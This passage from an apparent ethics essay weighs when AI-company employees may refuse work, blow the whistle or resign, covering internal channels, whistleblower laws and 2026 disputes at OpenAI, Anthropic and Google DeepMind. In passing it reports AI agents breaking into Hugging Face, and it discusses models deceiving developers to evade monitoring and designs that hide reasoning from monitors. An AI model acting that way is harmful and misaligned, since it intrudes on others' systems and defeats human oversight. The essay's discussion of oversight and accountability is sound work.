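All of these can be true of the same person, but they support different acts. The complaint that AI is moving too fast is mainly about policy, while the complaint that a company is hiding a grave risk, or knowingly risking other people's lives, is about justice. An employee who confuses the two may use coercion over what is only a disagreement about speed.

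### How sure she has to be

Sincerity makes an act conscientious but doesn't make it right. Parents who refuse vaccines because of bad science are sincere, but they still leave their children at risk of measles.

The correctness of the employee's forecast would be a better test if anyone could check it before she acts, but no one can, and she may not be able to check it afterwards either. If she puts the chance of disaster at 10% and no disaster happens, her estimate may still have been right.

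The remaining standard is reasonable evidence. Rawls's soldier may refuse an order if he "reasonably and conscientiously believes" that it plainly violates the principles governing war. Rawls doesn't always require certainty, since he thinks a person may even have a duty to stay out of an army if its aims are dubious enough and flagrantly unjust orders are likely enough. An employee of an AI company meets the standard if she can say what she saw and what innocent explanations she considered, and has put her case to someone competent who disagrees.

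How much evidence an employee needs depends on what she means to do. A vague worry is reason enough to ask a manager a question. She needs more evidence to refuse a task, and far more to do something that other people can't undo. Rawls says that the more doubtful a country's cause in a war, the stricter the limits on how it may fight. It is sensible to apply the same rule to an employee, with stricter limits on what she may do when the danger is more doubtful.

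The size of a possible disaster can't justify an action by itself, even when everyone's life is at stake. Some people will object that even a small chance of preventing such a disaster outweighs any other harm, but that reasoning would justify almost anything on almost no evidence, as long as the imagined loss was large enough. A colleague convinced that any delay will hand the world to a dictator could use it equally well.

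### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 AI projects (2%) are reckless. Staff recognise 80% of the reckless ones, which is 16, but they also wrongly condemn 10% of the other 980, which is 98. Of the 114 projects they condemn, only 16, or about 14%, are reckless.

If a colleague examines the same 114 projects independently and with the same accuracy, she will on average condemn 12.8 of the 16 reckless projects and 9.8 of the 98 sound ones. When both condemn a project, they are right in 12.8 cases out of 22.6, or about 57%. The odds that a project is reckless start at 2 to 98, and each independent condemnation multiplies them by eight, because staff are eight times as likely to condemn a reckless project as a sound one.

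The second alarm is much weaker evidence if both people relied on the same misleading test report. For example, if the colleague agrees with 95% of the correct alarms and 70% of the false ones, the chance that the project is reckless rises only to about 18%. The table gives more variations, also with invented numbers.

| Situation | Chance that the project is reckless |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 14% |
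| Two independent alarms | 57% |
| Two alarms based on the same evidence | 18% |
| One alarm, but an independent colleague looks and disagrees | 3.5% |
| One alarm, if staff wrongly condemn only 1% of sound projects | 62% |
| One alarm, if 10% of all projects are reckless | 47% |

In this example, an employee who is alone in her alarm is usually wrong, even though the staff are fairly good judges, because sound projects far outnumber reckless ones. An alarmed employee should therefore ask herself how often she would feel this alarmed about a sound project.

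But the example doesn't show that a well-placed insider is probably mistaken. Nobody knows how many real projects are reckless, and someone who has read the internal test logs may raise far fewer false alarms than one in ten. A document such as a written order to delete a failed test result can also be much better evidence than a general feeling of alarm, because a sound project would seldom produce one. Even a small chance of danger can justify some actions. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, although most fire alarms are false. Similarly, a 14% chance that a project is reckless is a good reason to ask for an independent review, but a very poor reason to sabotage the project.

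Many of the thousand people who signed the petition had probably read the same essays and heard about the same incidents, so their signatures amount to fewer than a thousand independent judgments. A colleague who stays silent may agree with the employee but be afraid for her job. The most helpful colleague would be one who has examined the evidence separately and is willing to tell the employee that she is wrong.

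She should be especially careful if she is the only one who wants to act. If ten people independently judge a sound project and each has, say, a 10% chance of wrongly condemning it, at least one will condemn it about 65% of the time. When anyone can act alone, the most alarmed person tends to act for the whole group, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

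## Trying internal and legal channels first, and knowing when they have failed

An employee who is the only one alarmed can easily find out whether she is wrong by telling someone who knows more than she does. This is one reason for the exhaustion condition, which requires her to try lawful and internal channels in good faith before she breaks a rule, unless those channels are plainly useless or too slow.

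An employee needs to try internal and legal channels first only when she wants to change what other people do, for example by giving documents to a journalist or blocking an entrance. Like Rawls's soldier, she may refuse to do something gravely wrong herself without appealing to anyone first.

### Why other channels come first

An employee who reports a concern internally may reach someone who can fix the problem. A safety lead who can postpone a release with one email may do more good than a newspaper article would, and with less harm to everyone. He may also know of a second test that she never saw. Often an internal complaint is the only way to get an independent colleague to check whether her concern is justified.

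Trying other channels first also makes disobedience harder to copy carelessly. Peter Suber argues in his encyclopedia article *Civil Disobedience* (1999) that King deliberately made his example difficult to imitate, partly by negotiating first. Suber also cites two critics, Waldman and Storing, who reply that careless people will imitate careful ones anyway. They may be right, since a colleague who sees a researcher praised for leaking after a year of documented complaints may leak after one bad meeting. But the record of complaints still lets others distinguish the two cases.

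Requiring staff to complain internally first has a drawback, because a complaint warns the people it is about. They can then delete a log or move the complainant to another project. Any sensible version of the requirement therefore has exceptions, and some whistleblower laws include them.

### Good faith without endless appeals

Taken literally, the condition that people exhaust legal channels first would forbid disobedience forever. Suber points out that activists can always write another letter or wait for another election, and an employee can always ask for another meeting. Rawls's version avoids this problem because it doesn't require people to try every legal means, and in extreme cases it may not require them to try any.

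That exception depends on how hopeless or slow an appeal would be, as well as on how grave the wrong is. The religious minority in Rawls's example could not expect a fair hearing from the legislature that had banned its religion, and its members would suffer while they waited. AI staff could easily claim the exception because no harm is more extreme than extinction, but a huge danger doesn't make a manager unwilling to listen. An employee who has told nobody therefore can't rely on the size of the danger alone.

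King faced the opposite demand when eight white clergymen in Birmingham called the demonstrations untimely and recommended negotiation and the courts. He replied that for Black Americans "wait" had almost always meant "never", and that they had already waited more than 340 years. In Suber's summary, King thought patience eventually perpetuates an injustice.

Yet King did wait when he had a reason to. He twice postponed the Birmingham campaign to keep it from becoming entangled in the city's mayoral election. He rejected waiting indefinitely. An employee can follow his example by asking the company for a decision date and waiting until then if it is early enough. But a memo that has gone unanswered for ten days doesn't entitle her to his argument, which rested on a long history of broken promises. Her case may still be more urgent than his in one respect, because a company can publish a model's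 weights in an afternoon and never get them back.

The American pacifist A. J. Muste went further than King. As Suber reports, Muste thought that people who fight an unjust law through legal channels disguise their dissent as conformity, which makes other dissenters underestimate how many people agree with them. The same danger exists inside a company, where twenty worried researchers who each complain privately to a manager may all believe they are alone. That is a good argument for complaining together rather than for skipping internal complaints.

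### A test for a failed channel

An employee can put four questions to herself, and somebody judging her later can check the answers.

1. Did she tell the right person, in writing, and give the evidence? The right person is someone who can stop or change the work. Grumbling to friends at lunch doesn't count, and neither does a message that the project "feels unsafe".
2. Did that person give a reasoned answer? "We repeated the test with the correct settings and the failure disappeared" is a reasoned answer if she can see the results. "Leadership is comfortable with this" is not. If she set a fair deadline and heard nothing, the channel has failed.
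3. Can an answer arrive before the harm? She should compare the date of the next step that nobody can undo with the date on which the committee will meet.
4. Does the company punish people for using the channel? Threats and sudden dismissals count, and so does a pattern of moving critics to work where they see nothing important.

The hardest case is when an employee raises a concern and gets a reasoned "no". If someone competent examined her evidence and disagreed, the channel worked, even though she didn't get what she wanted. Managers often gain from a quick release, so if she suspects bias, she should take the same evidence to someone with less to gain. If several competent people with no stake in the release all disagree with her, she is probably wrong.

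She should also be suspicious of her own claim that there is no time to raise the problem internally, because frontier AI companies release models so often that a deadline is almost always near. She can ask the company to hold off for a few days while somebody examines the evidence. If the evidence is serious and the company won't wait even that long, that suggests the internal channel isn't working.

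A company that punishes a complaint may still act on it, for example by firing the engineer who complained and then quietly fixing the flaw. The risk of punishment weakens her duty to use that channel, because losing her career is a lot to ask for the sake of procedure. But it doesn't show that other channels have failed. If her manager retaliates against critics, she has a reason to write to the board or a regulator, but not yet a reason to call a newspaper.

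### Managers, committees and boards

An employee's manager is usually the right person to start with, because he knows the project and can correct a simple misunderstanding in minutes. But he may also have promised his own boss a release date, so the employee should go to someone more senior if he doesn't answer, or immediately if her complaint is about him.

Large companies have safety committees above the managers, and boards above those committees. At OpenAI, the bodies responsible for safety include the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. A board can overrule a chief executive, but its members mostly know only what executives choose to tell them. They may first learn of a failed test from an employee's short memo with the evidence attached.

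California law now requires some AI companies to have an internal reporting channel. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. According to Plural Policy's summary of the bill, large frontier developers must let certain employees anonymously report information that they believe in good faith shows a serious danger or a breach of the law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary.

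These duties help with the test because they produce a dated record and put the complaint before people who might otherwise never see it. But they can be too slow, since a company could release a model between monthly updates, and an update may report only that the investigation continues. Anonymity also offers little protection if only three people have seen the test result.

### Outside assessors

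An outside assessor is an organisation that a company allows to examine its models or safety practices. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, inspect internal records of the attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that their report revealed much about the scale of the attack and the agents' behaviour, although the two groups called their investigation "brief".

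The companies have since made such arrangements more permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

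For a worried employee, an assessor has two advantages over a manager. It can judge technical evidence and has no bonus that depends on the release. It may also already have access to the systems in question, in which case the employee can point out a problem without revealing a secret. But an assessor can't order a company to stop, and because it works there by agreement and may want the agreement renewed, it has some reason to be tactful.

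Before she speaks, she should find out whether the agreement allows staff to approach the assessor on their own initiative, and on what subjects. An agreement that lets METR question employees may not allow them to send it documents.

### Regulators and the laws that protect whistleblowers

The next channel is a public authority. The laws differ considerably in whom they protect, and an employee who reports to the wrong recipient can lose protection altogether. The table simplifies the law as of December 2026, so she should see an employment lawyer before relying on it.

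| Law | Who has protection | For which disclosures | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | They have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it broke the Act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another such employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
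| New York's Labor Law, section 740 (the RAISE Act adds no protection of its own) | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | They reasonably believe that the employer is breaking a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor, or a public body once they have tried to tell the employer |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, together with the state's Whistleblower Act | Employees, with an internal reporting process for some of them | Good-faith reports of a breach of SB 315; the older Act also covers substantial and specific dangers to the public | Superiors, board members and government agencies |
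| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | They have reasonable grounds to believe that their information about a breach of EU law is true | The employer's internal channel or a public authority; the general public only in limited cases |

SB 53 is the most important of these for frontier AI staff, because most of the large American AI companies are based in California. Its definitions are narrow. Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. FindLaw's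 *California Code, Labor Code* shows that critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers what companies must publish and report, but leaves the protection of staff to the state's general whistleblower law. That older law has a well-drafted exhaustion condition. An employee who wants protection for going to a public body must first make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step if the danger to the public is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor would conceal or destroy evidence, or already knows about the problem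 and won't act.

Illinois copied much of its law from the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists mandatory independent audits and stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting among Illinois's additions. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the law creates no private right of action, so an employee can't sue a company just for breaking it. But the law amends the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of a breach, and that Act does allow employees to sue.

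The EU directive lets workers report internally or to a public authority, which must normally respond within three months, or six in justified cases. A worker who then goes public, including to the press, keeps her protection if nobody took appropriate action in time. She can also go public without reporting first if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or to fear retaliation or a cover-up if she reports to the authority. An engineer in San Francisco can report a breach of the AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office, but the directive may not protect her from an American employer.

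The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. It would protect employees and contractors who tell their employer, a regulator or Congress about a breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. It appears not to have become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

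### Dangers that break no law

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff report anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after those processes had failed. They accepted that staff should try other channels before going public, but wanted channels that would make this requirement fair.

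SB 53 closes part of the gap by letting employees who are responsible for assessing safety incidents report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no rule. That leaves out a recruiter who stumbles on an alarming memo, and many of the engineers who train the models. California's general whistleblower law covers them only if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of a law or regulation. Federal trade secret law similarly gives immunity to someone who confidentially passes a secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't help if the danger is legal.

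Suppose a company adopts a design that hides most of a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. A safety researcher thinks her team will no longer notice if the model starts planning something harmful. No law forbids the design. If the company's published safety framework promised to keep the reasoning visible, the change may break SB 53, which penalises a large developer for not following its own framework. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a reassuring statement that conceals the problem may break it too. But if the company promised nothing and said nothing false, she can report only the danger itself, and she would have to connect the design to a single disaster of a kind the Act lists.

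A report may achieve nothing even when the law fully protects the person who makes it. California's attorney general can seek penalties for a breach of SB 53, but the Act gives him no general power to halt a model because it is dangerous. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". European law goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can itself be a breach. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall.

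If an official replies that he has no power to act, that channel has failed as a way to stop the model. It may still have been worth using, because his reply is good evidence for legislators that there is a gap in the law. Legislators are the next people the employee can lawfully approach, and she can explain the gap to them without revealing anything confidential.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and had coined the term "pacing", which the petition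 for a slower frontier later used.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October it added that it had reached this conclusion "after a thorough investigation" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once, and shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

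The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter of 8 October to the three oversight bodies. They say they never knowingly went beyond their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. They write that Korbak followed the policies in force at the time, while the company was still working out rules for an unprecedented investigation. They also say that Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

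Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email account. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she accidentally clicked on a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

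The three also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had written about a supposedly less monitorable design. They said the article had damaged their work. They mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them. The letter asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve monitorability and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

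The reasons OpenAI gave them in person are also in dispute. Korbak said the company told him verbally, with no details and nothing in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI drew no link to METR when it answered Forlini. But in NPR's paraphrase, the company said the mishandling "went beyond" the work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint.

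OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the recipients or the policies involved, or published the findings of its investigation. Outsiders can't tell whether any written rule covered Korbak's conversations with METR at the time. METR declined to comment to NPR.

OpenAI's side deserves a fair hearing. Rules on sensitive information protect things that matter for safety, including model weights and details of attacks. A company that opens its records to outsiders has to trust the staff who deal with those outsiders. Deliberately reading an executive's email would be a serious offence in any office. Employers often withhold details of dismissals for privacy or on legal advice, so the lack of detail isn't evidence of a pretext. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The researchers had feared that it would use their dismissal to end its relationship with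 METR, but in November it made METR one of its embedded assessors.

The researchers' account is usefully specific. IT records could confirm or refute what Wang says about her access, and Balesni's managers know whether he consulted them. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. But the three are defending their own conduct, and they can't answer allegations they haven't heard. Even if Balesni removed sensitive details, as he says, people could honestly disagree about whether he removed enough.

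Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidentiality while its rules for this particular investigation were still changing. Then a researcher could reasonably believe he was doing his job while a manager reasonably believed the researcher was breaking the policy. That would make the channel dangerous to use even if nobody had meant to punish dissent.

A colleague still at the company can't tell whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is correct. Following the handling rules will keep her safe if OpenAI is right, but may not be enough if the researchers are. She therefore has good reason not to rely on informal permission to talk. She can ask for a written statement of whom she may talk to, on which subjects, and who must check documents first. If the company refuses, she can reasonably treat the assessor as an unsafe channel, though she still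 has others.

She also has a legal reason to choose a different recipient, because SB 53 doesn't list outside assessors among the recipients of protected disclosures. The statute could protect her if she sent evidence of a catastrophic danger to her superior or the attorney general, but might not if she sent the same evidence to METR. This is awkward, since METR may be the recipient best able to understand it.

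The dismissals make it more reasonable to report to the attorney general, leaving out hazardous details, before working through every internal committee. They don't show that OpenAI's managers or board ignore evidence of danger, and they would not by themselves justify taking confidential files to a journalist.

A lawsuit might eventually bring out the missing facts. An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If one of the three met that first requirement, OpenAI would have to say which policies that person broke and produce its evidence.

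## Refusing the work or resigning in public

An employee who has raised a concern and got nowhere can still refuse the task or leave the company, and she needs nobody's agreement to do either. It is harder to say whether the company should accommodate her refusal, and whether refusing achieves anything if a colleague takes over the task.

### What conscience entitles her to

In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Joseph Raz defended a limited right to conscientious objection but denied that citizens of a liberal state have a general right to civil disobedience. They can already vote, campaign and publish, so he saw no case for a right to break the law for political ends. A conscientious objector asks only that the state not force her to do what she believes is wrong. Raz thought a state that respects people's autonomy should be reluctant to force her even if her belief is mistaken.

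The right to conscientious objection is limited because other people may bear the burden when someone uses it. Raz thought it strongest against laws that protect people from themselves, and against laws that serve a public good to which each person contributes very little. It is much weaker if particular people would suffer because the objector didn't do her part. He also worried that a formal right would tempt people to deceive others or themselves about their motives, and would lead officials to pry into their consciences. He thought it better to avoid making laws that many people can't obey in good conscience.

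Raz was writing about the state, which can imprison an objector. A company can only dismiss her, so her claim against it is weaker. A fair employer can still use his reasoning. If any of ten engineers could do a task, excusing one would barely disrupt the work. The company could also let staff change projects without giving reasons, so that nobody has to judge whose conscience is genuine. It would have far more reason to insist if the objector were the only person who knew how to shut down a malfunctioning model.

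Raz gives the private objector a better claim than the political protester. Brownlee reverses that order in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), where she argues that people who object openly show deeper conviction than people who want only a private exemption. She looks for four signs of conscientious conviction:

1. The person acts consistently with what she says she believes, as far as she is able.
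2. She thinks the same judgment applies to other people in her position.
3. She doesn't dodge the costs of acting on it.
4. She is willing to explain it to others and hear their objections.

Suppose an engineer thinks a model could kill people but tells her manager only that she would "prefer a different project". If she really believes it, it's odd that she is content to let a colleague do the work. Brownlee is right that openness is a sign of conviction, but it is an imperfect one. An engineer whose visa depends on her job may believe the same thing just as deeply and say nothing, while some public dissenters enjoy the attention. A better reason to speak up is that colleagues who hear an engineer's reasons can check them, and one of them may know why she is wrong.

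### What armies and hospitals have learned

Governments and hospitals have dealt with refusal for much longer than AI companies have. American draft law exempted people who objected to all wars but not those who objected only to a particular war. The US Supreme Court upheld this distinction in *Gillette v. United States* (1971), partly because it doubted that officials could judge selective objections fairly.

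An AI company can accommodate selective refusal more easily than a general objection to building frontier models. An employee who refuses to train one particular model can do plenty of other work, and her colleagues learn from her refusal which project she thinks is dangerous. Someone who thinks nobody should build frontier models has little reason to work at the company.

Objectors to military service have usually had to do civilian work instead. Some British objectors in the First World War, known as absolutists, refused even that, because it would free another man to fight. An AI engineer could face the same problem if her manager moves her from a model she objects to onto a tool that speeds up the training of every model, including that one. Reassignment only solves her problem if the new work doesn't contribute to the model she objects to.

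Disputes over how far a refusal may extend have come up most often in medicine. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets staff refuse to participate in an abortion unless the treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury to her health. Two senior midwives in Glasgow argued that the Act also let them refuse to supervise and support colleagues who took part. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the right to refuse covered only hands-on participation.

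An AI company could draw a similar line between training a model and maintaining the computers that every project uses. That would be a reasonable limit on what the company has to accommodate, but it doesn't determine what an engineer may do in good conscience. If she thinks maintaining the computers is wrong too, she can resign. The emergency exception also applies well to AI companies. If a model is breaking into outside systems, the engineer on call should help contain it, whatever she thinks of the project.

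Refusal can be unfair to colleagues. Roughly two thirds of Italian gynaecologists decline to perform abortions, so their colleagues have to perform many more. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in *Conscientious Objection in Medicine* (2006) that people unwilling to provide legal and beneficial care should not be doctors. An AI company could similarly argue that an engineer who won't build AI should not work there.

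But the argument is weaker against the engineer. When a doctor refuses, a patient who needs treatment now may go without it, whereas few people depend on a particular AI model in that way before it exists. Doctors also know roughly what the job involves when they train for it, but an AI researcher may have joined to work on electricity grids and found a few years later that the company was selling the technology to armies.

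### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

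If only the consequences matter, George should obviously take the job, since his family would gain and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this was wrong. A theory that makes George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does requires him to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that useful. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, because George would no longer act on his own convictions.

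One could object that George's refusal protects his own integrity while the weapons get built faster. Williams didn't think integrity should always outweigh consequences. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought he probably should. So an AI employee with strong evidence that her presence was preventing a catastrophe would need a better reason to leave than her own discomfort. But she should be suspicious of her belief that she is preventing one, because it also justifies keeping her salary.

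Christopher Kutz replies differently in *Complicity* (2000), arguing that the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945 were accountable for what they did together, even though one aircraft fewer would have changed almost nothing. By the same reasoning, an engineer who knowingly works on a reckless project to train a model shares some responsibility for it even if it would have gone ahead without her, though she is less responsible than the executive who ordered it.

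The claim that someone else will do it can also be false. Chiodo, who teaches ethics in mathematics at Cambridge, titles his section on this argument "If you don't do it, someone else might (or might not)" in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). A replacement may take months to find and may do the work less well. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that staff at Google DeepMind's London office think the company would struggle to replace its researchers. These staff have an interest in believing this, and some want to form a union soon, before companies can say that AI could do the researchers' jobs too.

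How much replacement matters depends on her job. If she makes models more capable, her replacement will probably do much the same work, so her refusal is unlikely to make anything worse. If she tests models for dangerous behaviour, a careless successor might miss a fault she would have caught. When the most worried people leave a safety team, only the less worried remain. A tester should therefore be slower to leave than an engineer who trains models. If she does leave, she should first hand over what she knows about unsolved problems.

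### Refusing until the company fires her

In September 2026 people who follow AI safety argued online about whether worried staff should resign. One proposal was that they stay, openly refuse harmful work and see whether the company fired them. If no single task was plainly harmful but the company as a whole was, they would refuse all work until it changed course, for example by stopping its training runs.

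Supporters thought that a dismissal would be more powerful than a resignation. The headline "They fired her because she wouldn't work on something dangerous" would embarrass a company that recruits people by promising to be careful. Her colleagues would trust their managers less, so managers might prefer to negotiate. People also tend to believe a warning when the speaker takes a risk to give it, and she would be taking one, because other AI companies may not hire someone who could stop working at any moment. As long as she stays, the company can't give her position to someone less cautious.

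The main objection was that the company doesn't have to fire her. It can move her to a harmless job with no influence, wait until she makes an unrelated mistake and dismiss her for that. She would then lose control of the timing and the explanation. The dismissals at OpenAI a few weeks later support this worry whichever side is right, since outsiders still can't tell why the three researchers lost their jobs.

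A resignation is also easier to verify than a claim to have stayed and done nothing harmful, which hardly anyone outside the company can check. An employee who stays may not be sure herself that her work does no harm. A tool she builds for testing models may also help colleagues train them faster, and it's easy to find reasons for calling the work harmless when she has a lot to lose by stopping.

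The proposal combines two different acts, refusing work and resigning in public. An engineer who says "I won't work on this model" is making a limited objection, and her manager can give her something else to do. Refusing in this way is a sensible first step for most people. She should refuse openly and early enough for the manager to make other plans, and say exactly what she objects to and what she is willing to do instead. One participant in the debate joined OpenAI determined to do no harmful work, including work on making models more capable. That participant succeeded, but had a relaxed manager and an established reputation. New staff with less bargaining power could still ask whether they can refuse such work before they sign a contract.

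Refusing all work is much harder to defend. An employee who does nothing until the training runs stop is trying to force a change of policy, not just keeping out of something she thinks is wrong, so she needs stronger evidence and should have tried the other channels first. Drawing a salary for work she isn't doing will also look bad to the people she wants to persuade, although she could decline the pay. One person's refusal probably won't stop a training run, but if many colleagues join her, it becomes a strike, which has a chance of working.

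### Staying as cover

Critics of staying also argued that respected people, even those who do only safety research, protect a company's reputation just by working there. Outsiders may assume the company can't be very reckless if such careful people have stayed.

James Thomson, who worked on Asian policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, described something similar in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Officials with doubts about the war kept quiet to keep their influence over later decisions. Those known to have doubts were accepted as in-house critics. Both they and the colleagues who listened to them felt better afterwards, but the war continued.

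The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality may be the first to leave when it declines, which removes the people most likely to complain. An employee who stays to keep her influence can guard against fooling herself by writing down what she expects to change and by when. If the date passes and she can't name any decision she changed, she should probably stop counting her influence as a reason to stay.

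Someone who leaves quietly ends her own part in the work, and that may be all her conscience requires. She may have good reasons for silence, such as a sick child or a confidentiality agreement she can't afford to fight. But nobody learns why she left. If the company announces that she has left "to pursue other opportunities", her colleagues may conclude that she wasn't worried. She can easily avoid this by telling them and the board her reasons before she goes.

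### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, and that AI would soon produce "superhuman systems that can hack anything". He added that the fears inside the industry were not a "marketing stunt".

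Two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development. Neither company immediately answered Fortune's request for comment, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Coxon also gave up money. As Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before they own any of the shares they were promised, and Coxon left after four. He told the news site Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he accused both companies, so it's hard to see his statement as an attempt to help one of them.

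The sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He had spent only four months at Anthropic, and he told Axios that he had not personally seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He worried that competition would push teams to cut corners. He was honest in separating what he had seen from what he feared, and others who resign in public should do the same. His statement is a warning about where the industry is heading, and readers shouldn't take it as testimony that Anthropic has concealed something.

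As far as the published accounts show, Coxon revealed no secrets and damaged nothing, so his act needs much less justification than a leak. His act also prompted Hubinger's public warning. Readers could give more weight to Coxon's warning because an insider with a job to lose had confirmed part of it.

Few others can expect the same response. Participants in the September debate pointed out that a newspaper article about a resignation usually takes preparation, so someone who quits on impulse may go unnoticed. An employee who wants to resign publicly should plan what she will say before she gives notice, and have a lawyer check it against her contract.

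### Two departures from Google DeepMind

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Critics said the agreement could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. At least two DeepMind staff members later left over Google's military work.

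One was a research scientist who had spent months trying to prevent the agreement from inside. The researcher doubted that Google would care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but thought that a few people it couldn't easily replace might change its mind, and so planned to persuade a senior executive to take a stand. The researcher also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body, much of it on days off. DeepMind's chief executive asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but by the researcher's account no evaluation came back. Senior managers had said that Google wouldn't sign such an agreement. When it did, the researcher resigned without another job lined up.

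The researcher concluded that taking part in the discussions had achieved nothing, because the ethical limits in the agreement were not binding. That is a fair criticism of this agreement, though outsiders don't know what executives argued for in private. Internal objections can sometimes succeed, since Google seems to have withdrawn from bidding on a drone contract after an ethics review.

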